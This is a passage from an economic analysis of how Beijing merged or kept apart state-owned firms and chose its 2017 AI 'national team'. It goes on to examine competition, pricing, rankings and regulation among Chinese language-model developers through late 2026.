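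An industry source expected splitting Unicom to be hugely expensive, because its two mobile networks shared staff, base stations and equipment across more than 300 subsidiaries. Beijing was evidently willing to accept some cost to create a third competitor, six years before it ordered the train makers to stop competing.

### Waste or competition?

The planning agency complained that state companies wasted money by fighting each other. The Lowy Institute replied that this is what happens in competitive markets. It predicted that mergers would raise prices unless the new companies made "savage cuts to management ranks", and suggested that joint ventures could keep Chinese exporters from undercutting each other.

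Both sides have a case, and which one is stronger depends on what the companies duplicate. A second design team may come up with different ideas, as happened with Chengdu and Shenyang, but a second telephone mast near the first usually adds little. In 2014 the three carriers set up a joint company, China Tower, to build and share masts, while they went on competing for subscribers. This saved much of the duplicated spending that a merger would have saved, and callers could still choose between carriers.

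It also matters who benefits from low prices. When CSR undercut CNR in Buenos Aires, Argentine taxpayers benefited at the Chinese state's expense, whereas Chinese callers benefit when the country's phone carriers undercut each other. A state that cares about its own citizens therefore has much more reason to stop the price war in Argentina than the one at home. A joint export company would let it stop the undercutting abroad while keeping two suppliers for the domestic railway.

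Such an arrangement works only if exporters follow it, however, and the train makers' chamber of commerce could not make CSR get its prices approved. Coordination worked better in nuclear power. China National Nuclear and its rival China General Nuclear had each designed a large reactor. Under government pressure, they combined the designs into the Hualong One, and in 2016 they founded a joint venture to promote it abroad. They remained separate companies and still build their own power stations in China.

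The Lowy commentary is less persuasive when it assumes that competition will eliminate inefficient companies, because Beijing seldom let the losers in these industries go bankrupt. Planners were right that the duplicate factories that survived were wasteful. But merging the companies doesn't close those factories either, as AVIC had shown, and it leaves customers without an alternative supplier.

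### Which pairs stayed apart

Beijing merged the train makers, which competed for the same contracts, and the nuclear groups, which hardly competed at all, so overlap between the companies does not explain which ones it rejoined. It has cited both similarities and differences between companies' businesses as reasons to merge them.

The type of customer is a better clue to which companies were rejoined. Trains and ships were major exports, and a merged company might charge foreigners more. Telephone and oil companies have hundreds of millions of customers in China, who would notice higher prices and know who was responsible. The Lowy Institute mentioned talk around 2014 of reuniting the three big oil companies and merging China Telecom with China Unicom, but they all stayed separate, and the government licensed a fourth mobile carrier in 2019.

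Defence fits this pattern less well. The armed forces have good reason to want both CASC and CASIC, since each group can give a second opinion on the other's missiles. But they also buy from both ordnance groups, and the State Council decided to merge those. Perhaps a second source matters more for missiles than for rifles and shells, or perhaps the two aerospace groups are better at resisting a merger. With so few cases, an explanation that fits most of them may still be wrong.

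The fact that a pair of firms is still separate is also weak evidence that Beijing wants to keep it that way. The pairs that completed a merger had been separate for between 9 and 20 years. The ordnance groups had been separate for almost 26 years when the State Council decided to join them, and in 2024 their split would probably have seemed permanent.

Current policy favours smaller consolidations. At a November seminar, Li Zhen, a deputy head of SASAC, named three targets for consolidation: weak links in supply chains, scattered research resources and companies that compete with near-identical products (Xinhua, 2026). He told state firms to give up the old habit of having large companies absorb small ones, to build mergers around the most innovative company, and to avoid mergers that merely rescue a weak one. Central enterprises have carried out more than 1,100 consolidation projects since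 the start of 2025, involving about 6.8 trillion yuan of assets, according to Economic Daily (2026). More than 380 were in emerging strategic industries. Most such projects transfer a business or assets between owners, so Beijing can now concentrate an industry considerably without reducing the number of groups on SASAC's list.

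## The AI national team named in 2017

In November 2017, China's science ministry chose four companies to lead national AI projects, and newspapers called them the AI "national team". SASAC owned none of them. Baidu ran the country's main search engine, Alibaba its biggest online shopping sites and Tencent its most popular messaging app, WeChat. The much smaller iFlytek made speech-recognition software. The ministry gave each company a different field, so it was dividing up work more than making them compete.

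### A plan that named no companies

The State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Sixteen months earlier, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Ding (2018) reports in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's win a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials.

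The plan's targets, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), rise steeply.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the leading countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

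Ding calculated that the core industry would have to grow tenfold in three years to reach the 2020 target.

The State Council wanted companies to choose the technologies and take the lead on product standards, while the government planned, regulated and supported them. But it also wanted to use the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings". The officials who divided the weapons makers in 1999 were similarly torn when they asked for competition that was "moderate" or "proper".

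The plan called for five kinds of shared "innovation platforms", for purposes ranging from open-source software to self-driving vehicles and safety testing. The State Council didn't name any companies to run them, but it wanted China to produce world-leading companies in drones, speech recognition and pattern recognition, where it thought the country was already strong.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the plan as the start of a period of ambitious goals, heavy investment and minimal regulation. The city of Tianjin had already announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out. Ding considers it a misconception that China's AI effort was monolithic. Ministries, cities, laboratories and companies were all pursuing their own interests.

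### Four companies, four fields

On 15 November 2017 the science ministry held a meeting to start carrying out the plan. The ministry announced the first four "open innovation platforms", according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a summary by USITO, an American technology trade office in Beijing. For each platform, one company would build a set of AI tools, data or services for others to use. Meng and Dai reported in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'* that Baidu and iFlytek confirmed their selection.

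All four companies already had products in their fields. *AI 'national team' to boost technological development in China* (Guo, 2017), written for the state broadcaster CGTN, describes these products.

| Company | Assigned field | What it already had |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Autonomous driving | Apollo, open-source driving software released in July 2017, with more than 6,000 developers |
| Alibaba | Smart cities | City Brain, launched in Hangzhou in October 2016 and controlling 128 traffic signals |
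| Tencent | Medical imaging | Miying, launched in August 2017 and in use at more than ten hospitals |
| iFlytek | Voice | Speech recognition, and a text-input app with more than 500 million users |

New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that none of these projects was new and that officials seemed keen to take credit for them. An Alibaba executive said that traffic in Hangzhou was already moving 15% faster thanks to City Brain. If so, the company did it without a national title. The ministry picked companies that were already ahead, so their later success is weak evidence that being picked helped them.

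None of the four had to outperform another to keep its title. Tencent's position in medical imaging, for example, did not depend on how well Baidu's cars drove. The scheme therefore lacked the rank-based prizes that Lazear and Rosen analysed. It also provided little of the insurance against failure that Nelson described. The ministry backed one company in each field, and iFlytek's speech recognition could not replace Baidu's driving software if that failed.

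The four companies gained a formal channel to the government. The ministry set up an advisory committee on AI strategy, and New America's list of the committee's 27 members includes one from each company. The only other member from a technology start-up was the founder of Horizon Robotics, which designed AI chips. Most of the rest were senior academics.

### Rivals in one another's fields

The ministry gave the companies responsibilities but no monopolies. Unlike AVIC II, which had no plant for building modern fighters, Alibaba could start a medical project by hiring some doctors and programmers.

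DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) found that many of the chosen companies were competing in each other's fields, some of which overlapped anyway. Alibaba's representative on the advisory committee, Min Wanli, had worked on the company's "ET Medical Brain", which was in Tencent's field. Baidu's representative, Wang Haifeng, listed among his specialities speech, which was iFlytek's field.

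The companies also duplicated each other's work on software frameworks, the toolkits programmers use to build AI systems. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, each released one. SenseTime had about 600 researchers, and one of its founders said 30–40% of them worked on its framework, Parrots, and its computing infrastructure. Gregory Allen, an American analyst who visited China four times in the second half of 2018, met no computer scientist outside SenseTime who had heard of Parrots, he writes in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019).

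An Hui, who ran a research institute under the industry ministry, complained about this sort of repetition in the South China Morning Post's *'Made in China 2025'*. He said that companies tended to develop the same applications separately and that innovation needed "overall guidance". State planners had the same complaint about train makers and oil companies.

An was right that this cost money, but the companies were spending mostly their own, and Chinese developers depended heavily on frameworks from Google and other American companies. If Washington had cut off access, China would have needed only one good replacement, and four attempts made it more likely to have one. A planner who had told three of the Chinese companies to stop in 2018 would have had to guess which framework programmers would eventually prefer.

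### From four platforms to fifteen

In 2018 the ministry added SenseTime to the team and assigned it "intelligent vision". In Shanghai on 29 August 2019, the ministry announced ten more companies. EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* (2019) lists them with their fields.

| Company | Assigned field |
|---|---|
| Yitu | Vision computing |
| Megvii | Image sensing |
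| Hikvision | Video sensing |
| Huawei | Basic software and hardware |
| Ping An | Inclusive finance |
| JD.com | Supply chains |
| Xiaomi | Smart homes |
| Qihoo 360 | Cybersecurity |
| TAL | Education |
| Mininglamp | Marketing |

Four weeks before the announcement, the ministry had published guidelines for the platforms, translated in CSET's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019). In principle, each field would have only one platform, and the fields should be clearly distinct. But SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision all worked on facial recognition, and "image sensing" is hard to distinguish from "vision computing". Since the ministry could define a field as narrowly as it liked, the rule did not force it to choose between the four companies.

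The guidelines required the company running each platform to do research in its field, turn the results into products, share software and data with outsiders, and help smaller companies and entrepreneurs. The company could share by publishing standard test data, offering a library of trained models, or letting other companies' programs connect to its own. For instance, a start-up making a voice-controlled lamp could use iFlytek's speech recognition instead of developing its own.

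To run a platform, a company had to be a technical leader in its field and commit its own money, staff and infrastructure. It could nominate itself or ask its provincial science department to do so. An expert panel then questioned the company about its proposal and gave an opinion, and the ministry made the final choice.

Those experts could include people who already ran platforms, who would know the technology but might also be judging a competitor. Under these rules, SenseTime's platform manager could have sat on the panel for Megvii, SenseTime's closest rival. It is unclear how much the panels mattered in 2019. The ministry invited applications, examined them and chose ten winners in only four weeks, so it may already have had most of the names in mind.

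Each company had to report on its platform every year. CSET's introduction describes the ministry as free to close any platform at any time for any reason. The text itself gives two grounds for closure: the company can no longer do the job, or the platform has "a negative effect on society". An official could probably fit most complaints under the second ground.

### What the title was worth

The guidelines offer no fixed grant and make the companies the main source of funding. A company could recover some of the cost by charging for its technology.

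State money was available elsewhere. In October 2017 four central bodies had launched a separate Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) describes it as a way for the government to pick winners and distribute subsidies. The start-up iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI competition in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and a 20 million yuan investment from a state-backed fund. That much money might decide whether a start-up survives, but it was about an hour's revenue for Tencent in 2017.

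Membership in the national team may still have helped companies get other state funds. Allen noted that China did not disclose its total AI spending, so it is hard to tell how much the 15 received.

Access to public data and facilities was probably worth more to the companies than cash. DigiChina links the title to places for Baidu to test cars, city infrastructure for Alibaba, medical data for Tencent, courts for iFlytek and surveillance systems for SenseTime. The guidelines are much vaguer and say only that the ministry and the provinces will support the platforms. Companies also arranged access locally. Tencent worked with a Shenzhen hospital on screening patients for eye disease, and iFlytek worked with Shanghai's courts on case-handling software. They might have made such deals without the title, as Alibaba did when Hangzhou let it control traffic signals.

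SenseTime executives told Allen that the title gave them a privileged position in setting national technical standards. This is plausible, because the State Council's plan encouraged AI companies to help write standards, and a company whose data format becomes the national standard doesn't have to rebuild its products to comply. But DigiChina observes that open standards can also help the government keep one company from dominating, since customers can switch suppliers more easily when different products work together.

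The executives also said the government meant the title to reassure them that state-owned companies would not enter their business. SenseTime co-founder Bing Xu said in December 2018 that his company was "very lucky" to be private and working on such an important technology, since governments had historically kept nuclear and rocket technology for themselves.

The 2017 plan and the 2019 guidelines contain no promise of this protection. SenseTime was also raising money from investors, who would have welcomed an assurance that the state would not compete with it. Even if SenseTime had received such an assurance privately, the ministry still gave the neighbouring field of "video sensing" to a state-controlled rival in 2019. That rival was Hikvision, whose controlling shareholder is China Electronics Technology Group, a central state-owned enterprise.

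The title signaled official approval, which presumably impressed local governments choosing suppliers. It was less useful abroad, and DigiChina warned that it might make expansion in rich countries harder. By the end of 2019, the United States had restricted exports of American technology to six of the 15 companies, including iFlytek, SenseTime and Huawei. Washington gave other reasons, such as surveillance in Xinjiang, so the companies would probably have been restricted even without the title.

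The title did not protect companies from their own government either. In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominance in online retail. Three months later the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, the main business of TAL, which had been responsible for the national education platform for less than two years.

### Private champions and AVIC

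Unlike AVIC, most of the companies on the national team belonged to private investors, some of them foreign. In 2017 Alibaba's largest shareholder was SoftBank of Japan, and Tencent's was Naspers of South Africa. The state did hold a minority stake in iFlytek through China Mobile.

The ministry's main formal sanction was to close a platform. A company that lost its title would keep its engineers, software and customers, and could continue the same work under another name. Beijing would have to use its general powers over private companies to punish Baidu severely, and those powers had little to do with the platforms.

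The arrangement also cost the state less than AVIC had. Baidu's shareholders paid for most of Apollo, so its managers had to persuade investors that self-driving cars would eventually make money. In Kornai's terms, Baidu had a harder budget constraint than AVIC.

Like AVIC I and AVIC II, the champions worked in fields too different to compare easily with one another. But they had competitors outside the team, so officials could compare Baidu's cars with those of several start-ups. For most of AVIC's products, the only useful comparison was with foreign manufacturers.

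### What companies gained from police contracts

The best evidence on how the Chinese state has shaped AI companies concerns what it buys from them. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines facial recognition, which needs enormous numbers of pictures of faces. Chinese police have such pictures from street cameras. A company that analyses them for the police may be able to reuse the data, or the algorithms it trained on them, in a product for shops.

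The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese companies that made facial-recognition AI and searched a database of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found 28,023 contracts involving at least one of these companies. They also collected the companies' software registrations with the industry ministry and used a machine-learning model to classify each program as commercial, government or general.

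A simple comparison of companies with and without police contracts would be misleading, because the police may choose companies that were going to do well anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had all won a police contract. They called a company's first contract "data-rich" if the area had more surveillance cameras per resident than the median when the police awarded it, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Their main equation was

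y_it = Σ β1T × T_it × Data_i + Σ β2T × T_it + α_t + γ_i + ε_it,

where y_it is the number of commercial programs that company i has released by half-year t. T_it marks how long before or after its first contract that half-year falls, and Data_i is 1 if the contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise. The terms α_t and γ_i remove changes common to all companies and lasting differences between them, and ε_it is the remaining error. β2T traces output around a data-scarce contract, so β1T is the extra output that comes with a data-rich one.

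| First police contract | Additional commercial programs after three years | Additional government programs after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Data-rich | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The differences equal 20.2% of earlier output for commercial programs and 51.9% for government ones. Most of the growth in the table came with contracts of either kind, but that growth is harder to attribute to the contracts because companies may win their first one when they are already expanding. The extra 1.9 commercial programs are better evidence that data helped.

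The companies with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital to begin with, which could have biased the result. But the two groups' output followed similar trends before the contracts, and the estimate barely changed when the researchers controlled for age, funding and earlier output. The result also held when they counted only major releases or left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai.

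The measurements are less certain. The researchers could count cameras but could not see which files each company received. Their model identified a program's intended customer correctly only 72% of the time, and the count of programs does not measure how good or profitable they were.

A subsidy to one group of companies can harm their competitors, for example by helping the favoured companies hire away the best engineers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found no detectable harm of this kind to facial-recognition companies without government contracts. Companies with contracts innovated more and were more likely to export. The study also found that local governments bought more of this technology after unrest and that the technology helped them suppress further protests, so the state had a strong reason to keep buying it regardless of the effect on the industry.

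None of this measures the effect of being on the national team. The science ministry chose 15 companies, while 1,095 facial-recognition companies had won at least one government contract, and local police forces awarded the contracts in the main comparison. The title might have helped SenseTime or Megvii win data-rich contracts, but the research does not test this. A proper test would compare companies that narrowly won a title with applicants that narrowly missed one, but the guidelines provide for announcing only the winners.

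The contracts made AI companies compete on price, which the titles did not, though the police forces were probably just trying to buy surveillance systems. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that data-rich contracts attracted more bidders and lower bids, which suggests that companies were willing to give up some income to get the data.

### The first four platforms by 2026

Autonomous driving, Baidu's field, produced the most visible business. By November 2025, Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had provided more than 17 million rides. Baidu had released Apollo, its self-driving platform, before it received the title. Despite Baidu's title, Pony.ai and WeRide, which were not among the 15 companies, were also running driverless taxis in large Chinese cities.

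Hangzhou kept City Brain, and Xi Jinping visited its control centre in March 2020. Other cities could choose among Alibaba and several competitors, including Huawei and Tencent. Tencent held the national team title for medical imaging, but a start-up called Keya Medical developed the first AI imaging software that China approved in the strictest class of medical device, in January 2020. iFlytek remained one of the country's leading speech companies despite the American restrictions.

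The ministry that had chosen the team lost influence in 2023, when a government reorganisation moved its responsibility for developing high-tech industries to the industry ministry. By then AI companies were turning to large language models, which did not fit neatly into any of the fields assigned in 2017. All four original members trained such models, but so did DeepSeek, which had not existed when the ministry chose the team. By 2026 DeepSeek was partly state-owned, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) attributed its valuation to its reputation as a national champion and to expectations of state support.

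## Language-model firms the state did not choose

By late 2026, Alibaba, an original member of the AI national team, was among China's leaders in large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Three start-ups founded after the science ministry named the team in November 2017, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu, were also among the leaders.

### The leaders in late 2026

The website Arena ranks models by showing users answers from two unnamed models and asking which they prefer. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models difficult tasks in coding, science and office work, and combines the results into an index. The table uses Arena's rankings for 16–22 November, from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), and the index that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October. A dash means the source lists no result.

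| Developer | National team field | Arena, overall | Arena, website building | Arena, multi-step tasks | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | None | 22nd | 17th | 24th | 46 |
| Alibaba | Smart cities (2017) | 26th | 9th | 18th | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) | None | 30th | – | – | 32 |
| DeepSeek | None | – | 23rd | – | 32 |
| Tencent | Medical imaging (2017) | – | 26th | 21st | – |
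| Xiaomi | Smart homes (2019) | – | 30th | 30th | – |

In the overall ranking, Moonshot scored 1,488, Alibaba 1,484 and Zhipu 1,482. With margins of error of four or five points, that is a tie. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 1,527. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so a model that is D points ahead of another should win this share of the votes between them:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

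Google's 39-point lead over Moonshot means it would win about 56% of the votes between the two. Few users would notice the difference in a single conversation.

The Artificial Analysis index shows a wider gap. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, 12 points more than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 26 more than the DeepSeek and Zhipu models. On the previous version, the best open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run) had trailed by only three points. Artificial Analysis had since replaced several tests, and 60% of the new index relies on questions or answers that developers cannot see in advance. Chinese developers may have tuned their models to published tests, or the new tasks may favour companies with more computing power.

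ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was never on the national team and is missing from the table, but it may have the biggest AI business of them all. Caixin Global (2025) reported that its cloud arm held 37.5% of the Chinese market for renting access to models in the first half of 2025. In March 2026 its Dola-Seed 2.0 was the best Chinese model on Arena, according to Stanford University figures reported by Fortune (2026). 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) shows two versions of its video generator ranked sixth and seventh in the world in mid-November, just ahead of one from Alibaba.

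These firms' rankings change quickly. In April, Moonshot and Xiaomi tied for the best open-weight model in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In early August, Alibaba's new Qwen3.8-Max was fifth in the world on Arena and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 13th, according to that week's edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Sixteen weeks later, Qwen3.8-Max had fallen to 26th, although it had lost only 12 points, and Kimi K3 had dropped nine places even though its score had risen by three. The best Chinese model trailed the leader by 39 points in March, 13 in August and 39 again in late November.

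### How the 2017 list fared

In the *Fortune* article *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) names 15 Chinese companies that build their own models. Seven of them had been on the national team, including all four of its original members.

Of the four, Alibaba and Tencent still compete near the top in China, but IT之家 lists no Baidu or iFlytek model among the Chinese ones in Arena's overall and website-building rankings. Baidu was the first of them to start, releasing its Ernie chatbot in March 2023. Three years later its Ernie 5.0 preview scored 29 on the index then in use (Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* (2026)), and a Tencent preview scored 42 the next month (Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* (2026)). The comparison is a little unfair to Baidu because its model was five months older. But in August, Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race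 with US* (2026) described Baidu's bet on AI as "sputtering".

The ministry understandably missed the start-ups, since none of them existed when it chose companies for self-driving cars and medical scans. Zhipu was founded in 2019, MiniMax in 2021, and Moonshot and DeepSeek in 2023. Officials can assign companies only to fields they have thought of, and the research paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was only five months old when the ministry made its choices.

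ByteDance's omission is harder to explain. By 2019 it was already one of China's largest internet companies, and its apps relied on AI to choose what users saw. The ministry added ten companies that August, including one for marketing and one for education, but not ByteDance.

The success of Alibaba and Tencent is also weak evidence for the list's value. They had data centres, engineers and plenty of cash, and anyone naming China's biggest technology companies in 2017 would have picked both.

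### A hundred models and a price war

Within a year of Baidu's launch, Chinese companies, universities and institutes released well over a hundred large models. The Chinese press called this the "war of a hundred models". Much of the underlying research was public and many of the models did similar things, so customers could switch easily and developers competed on price.

DeepSeek began the price war in early May 2024 by charging 1 yuan to read a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. ByteDance went lower nine days later. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) says ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, but 99% is how far Doubao's launch price of 0.8 yuan was below what competitors charged. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Alibaba cut the price of one model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan per million tokens, and Baidu made two smaller models free.

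ByteDance could fund a price war from its advertising revenue. If a million tokens cost 1 yuan to process and sell for 0.8 yuan, a company processing a trillion tokens a day would lose 200,000 yuan a day, or 73 million yuan a year. That loss would be negligible for ByteDance but nearly a quarter of Zhipu's 2024 revenue.

DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model permanent in May 2026. Lin expected competitors to retaliate, with "no price floor in sight". The prices that IT之家 listed six months later only partly support this prediction. The last column gives the cost of a hypothetical job in which the model reads a million tokens and writes 200,000.

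| Model | Developer | Dollars per million tokens read | Dollars per million tokens written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | Xiaomi | 0.14 | 0.28 | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.60 | $0.27 |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu | 1.40 | 4.40 | $2.28 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | 1.50 | 4.50 | $2.40 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.00 | 10.00 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.00 | 10.00 | $4.00 |
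| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8.00 | 40.00 | $16.00 |

The price war among Chinese AI firms seems most intense for models that are easy to replace. The cheapest Chinese models cost almost nothing, but Moonshot charged as much as Google for a model that few Chinese competitors could match.

Not every price cut is self-destructive, because costs have fallen too. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the average task on one of Alibaba's internal tests cost $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max and $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. Alibaba had cut its price per token by only a quarter, but the cost per task fell 62% because the new model needed fewer tokens to do the same work.

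### DeepSeek and open weights

DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 performed about as well as the world's best chatbots, according to Fortune (2025), and cost far less to develop. DeepSeek put the final training run of R1's base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of chips. Gul writes that the news reduced the value of American technology stocks by $1 trillion.

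DeepSeek also let anyone download R1. Within weeks Tencent was offering it in its chatbot, alongside Tencent's own model. Baidu had been charging for its best models. In March it made all of them free to chatbot users, weeks earlier than planned, and in June it released an open-weight version of Ernie 4.5.

Open rivalry among language-model firms wastes less effort than the more secretive rivalry between the aircraft makers Chengdu and Shenyang. DeepSeek published its methods along with its model, so its rivals did not have to rediscover them. But developers who borrow from one another are more likely to share the same weaknesses.

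Artificial Analysis (2025) found in mid-2025 that China's best developers had cut the American lead from more than a year to less than three months. A year later, BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lead was about seven months. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI measure the gap differently, so it may not have grown. BOFIT also noted that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese.

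Some of the leading firms are becoming less willing to release their models' weights. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max to itself in November, though it had released those of earlier flagships, and Moonshot had not yet released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. Giving a model away can help a struggling developer win attention, but a leading developer that does so loses customers who would have paid. Tencent, however, released an open-weight preview of Hy4 in August, with 770 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, up from 295 billion in its July model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*).

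### Engineers, shareholders and newcomers

Lin notes that China's main AI developers are all within a two-hour flight of one another and constantly hire each other's staff. ByteDance and Tencent have offered researchers millions. AI researchers change companies by choice, for money, whereas in the telephone industry the Party moved chief executives between competitors, perhaps to reduce the rivalry. Lin thinks companies should train more new people instead of poaching, which leaves the former employers worse off. But poaching also spreads good methods around the industry, and high salaries give students a reason to enter it.

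Training models costs far more than most start-ups earn from them. Zhipu lost 2.96 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax, and each company raised more than half a billion dollars. The money Zhipu raised would cover about 16 months of losses at the 2024 rate.

Companies with other businesses kept entering the AI model race anyway. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares the phone maker Xiaomi to Apple, the food-delivery company Meituan to DoorDash, and the video-game maker miHoYo to Epic Games. Gul reports that Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within 12 months of their first release in 2025. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 came out in June 2026 and was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. Gul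 treats that as Meituan's entry into the race, although the company had released an earlier LongCat model in 2025.

Success on OpenRouter depends partly on price, and Xiaomi's Flash model is the cheapest in the table. These companies do not need to make much money from selling access to their models. Xiaomi can use its own in phones and cars, and Meituan can use LongCat to answer customers. A price war that ruins a start-up may therefore do little to discourage them.

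### Registration without a quota

The central government still regulated this market. The Carnegie Endowment dates the end of China's lightly regulated period to early 2020, well before the first chatbots. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also put it through a security assessment and register it. Under technical guidance from February 2024, developers should keep at least 2,000 test questions and ensure that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. The Jamestown Foundation describes information control as a core design requirement of Chinese AI governance.

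These rules determine what chatbots may say but not how many companies may run them. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, whereas China has four mobile carriers. The first group cleared for public release, in August 2023, included Baidu and SenseTime from the national team but also ByteDance, Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax. Alibaba, another national team member, was cleared about two weeks later, so membership evidently did not guarantee a place in the first group.

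Registration takes time and money, which is harder on small companies. But the rules exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China, so a start-up can train a model and sell it abroad first. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) finds that Chinese developers have built models that compete well on the world market despite censorship at home.

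The rules have probably affected competition most by keeping foreign companies out. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and a foreign company that wanted to offer a chatbot there would need to satisfy the same censors as Chinese firms. Chinese developers therefore compete mainly with one another for users at home. Chinese aircraft makers had less protection, since airlines could import a better jet from Brazil.

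### Cities with their own favourites

Local governments have done more than Beijing to back particular companies. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, found that central regulators both restrict and promote AI, while local ones promote it. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments, essentially all of them, funding AI companies. In its AI plan, Anhui province gives competition with other regions as the reason for its investments.

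Some local governments back companies from elsewhere. In March 2025, Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots at Tsinghua University, raised about $257 million from state-backed investors in other cities. The largest share came from Hangzhou, the home of its competitor DeepSeek, which had become world-famous two months earlier.

Hangzhou may only have wanted Zhipu to open offices and hire people there. But the city's investment also helped keep a second strong developer in business, which gave China some insurance without a national planner having to decide that two developers were better than one.

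Beijing has long judged officials partly by how their provinces compare with others, as Maskin and colleagues showed. This rivalry works less well for choosing AI companies. A mayor may get credit for announcing a laboratory and move to another post before it fails. Local government money can also cover a start-up's losses, creating what Kornai called a soft budget constraint.

It is unclear how much this money has contributed to the best models. DeepSeek, the most successful of the start-ups, relied on its founder's hedge fund, which had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022.

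### Who left the race

Lin says the 2024 price cuts severely weakened mid-sized companies, and cites a count of nearly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that had stopped operating by August of that year. He also puts the number of AI companies in China at 5,100. The two figures must be based on different definitions, and most of the 80,000 probably never trained a model.

Three better-known start-ups show more clearly what leaving can look like.

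| Company | What happened |
|---|---|
| Light Years Beyond | Meituan bought it for about 2 billion yuan in June 2023, months after it began |
| 01.AI | Moved work on its largest models into a joint laboratory with Alibaba in January 2025, then sold services based on DeepSeek's models |
| Baichuan | Narrowed its focus to medicine in 2025 |

None of these firms closed in the ordinary sense. Two passed people or work to larger technology companies, and Gul still lists Baichuan among the companies that maintain their own models. Market pressure was concentrating talent in companies with other sources of income, without an order from SASAC or anyone else.

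But new competitors arrived at least as fast as old ones gave up. Artificial Analysis found "no consolidation of the race in 2025", though it was describing the whole world, not China alone. In China, Xiaomi entered that year, and in April 2026 one of its models tied for best open-weight model. If the number of competitors is falling, the losses are mainly among start-ups that depend on outside investment.

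### Three explanations

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the system "managed pluralism". She describes it with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage includes power stations, data centres, chips and trained people. China has twice the energy capacity of the United States, and a project launched in 2022 moves computing work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheaper land and electricity. Universities produce many AI graduates, and provinces compete to attract them.

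State spending on power stations and universities explains why so many Chinese companies could attempt large models. Zhipu came out of a state university, and every developer needs electricity and engineers. This spending explains less about which companies succeeded, because most governments build power stations and pay for universities, but few countries have a company comparable to DeepSeek.

The state manages competition among language-model developers only in a weak sense compared with its control of AVIC. In AVIC's case, it decided how many aircraft groups there were, what they made, who ran them and whether they survived. It did not limit the number of language-model developers or assign them fields, but it did set the rules on content, and its local branches influenced developers' funding and sometimes their survival.

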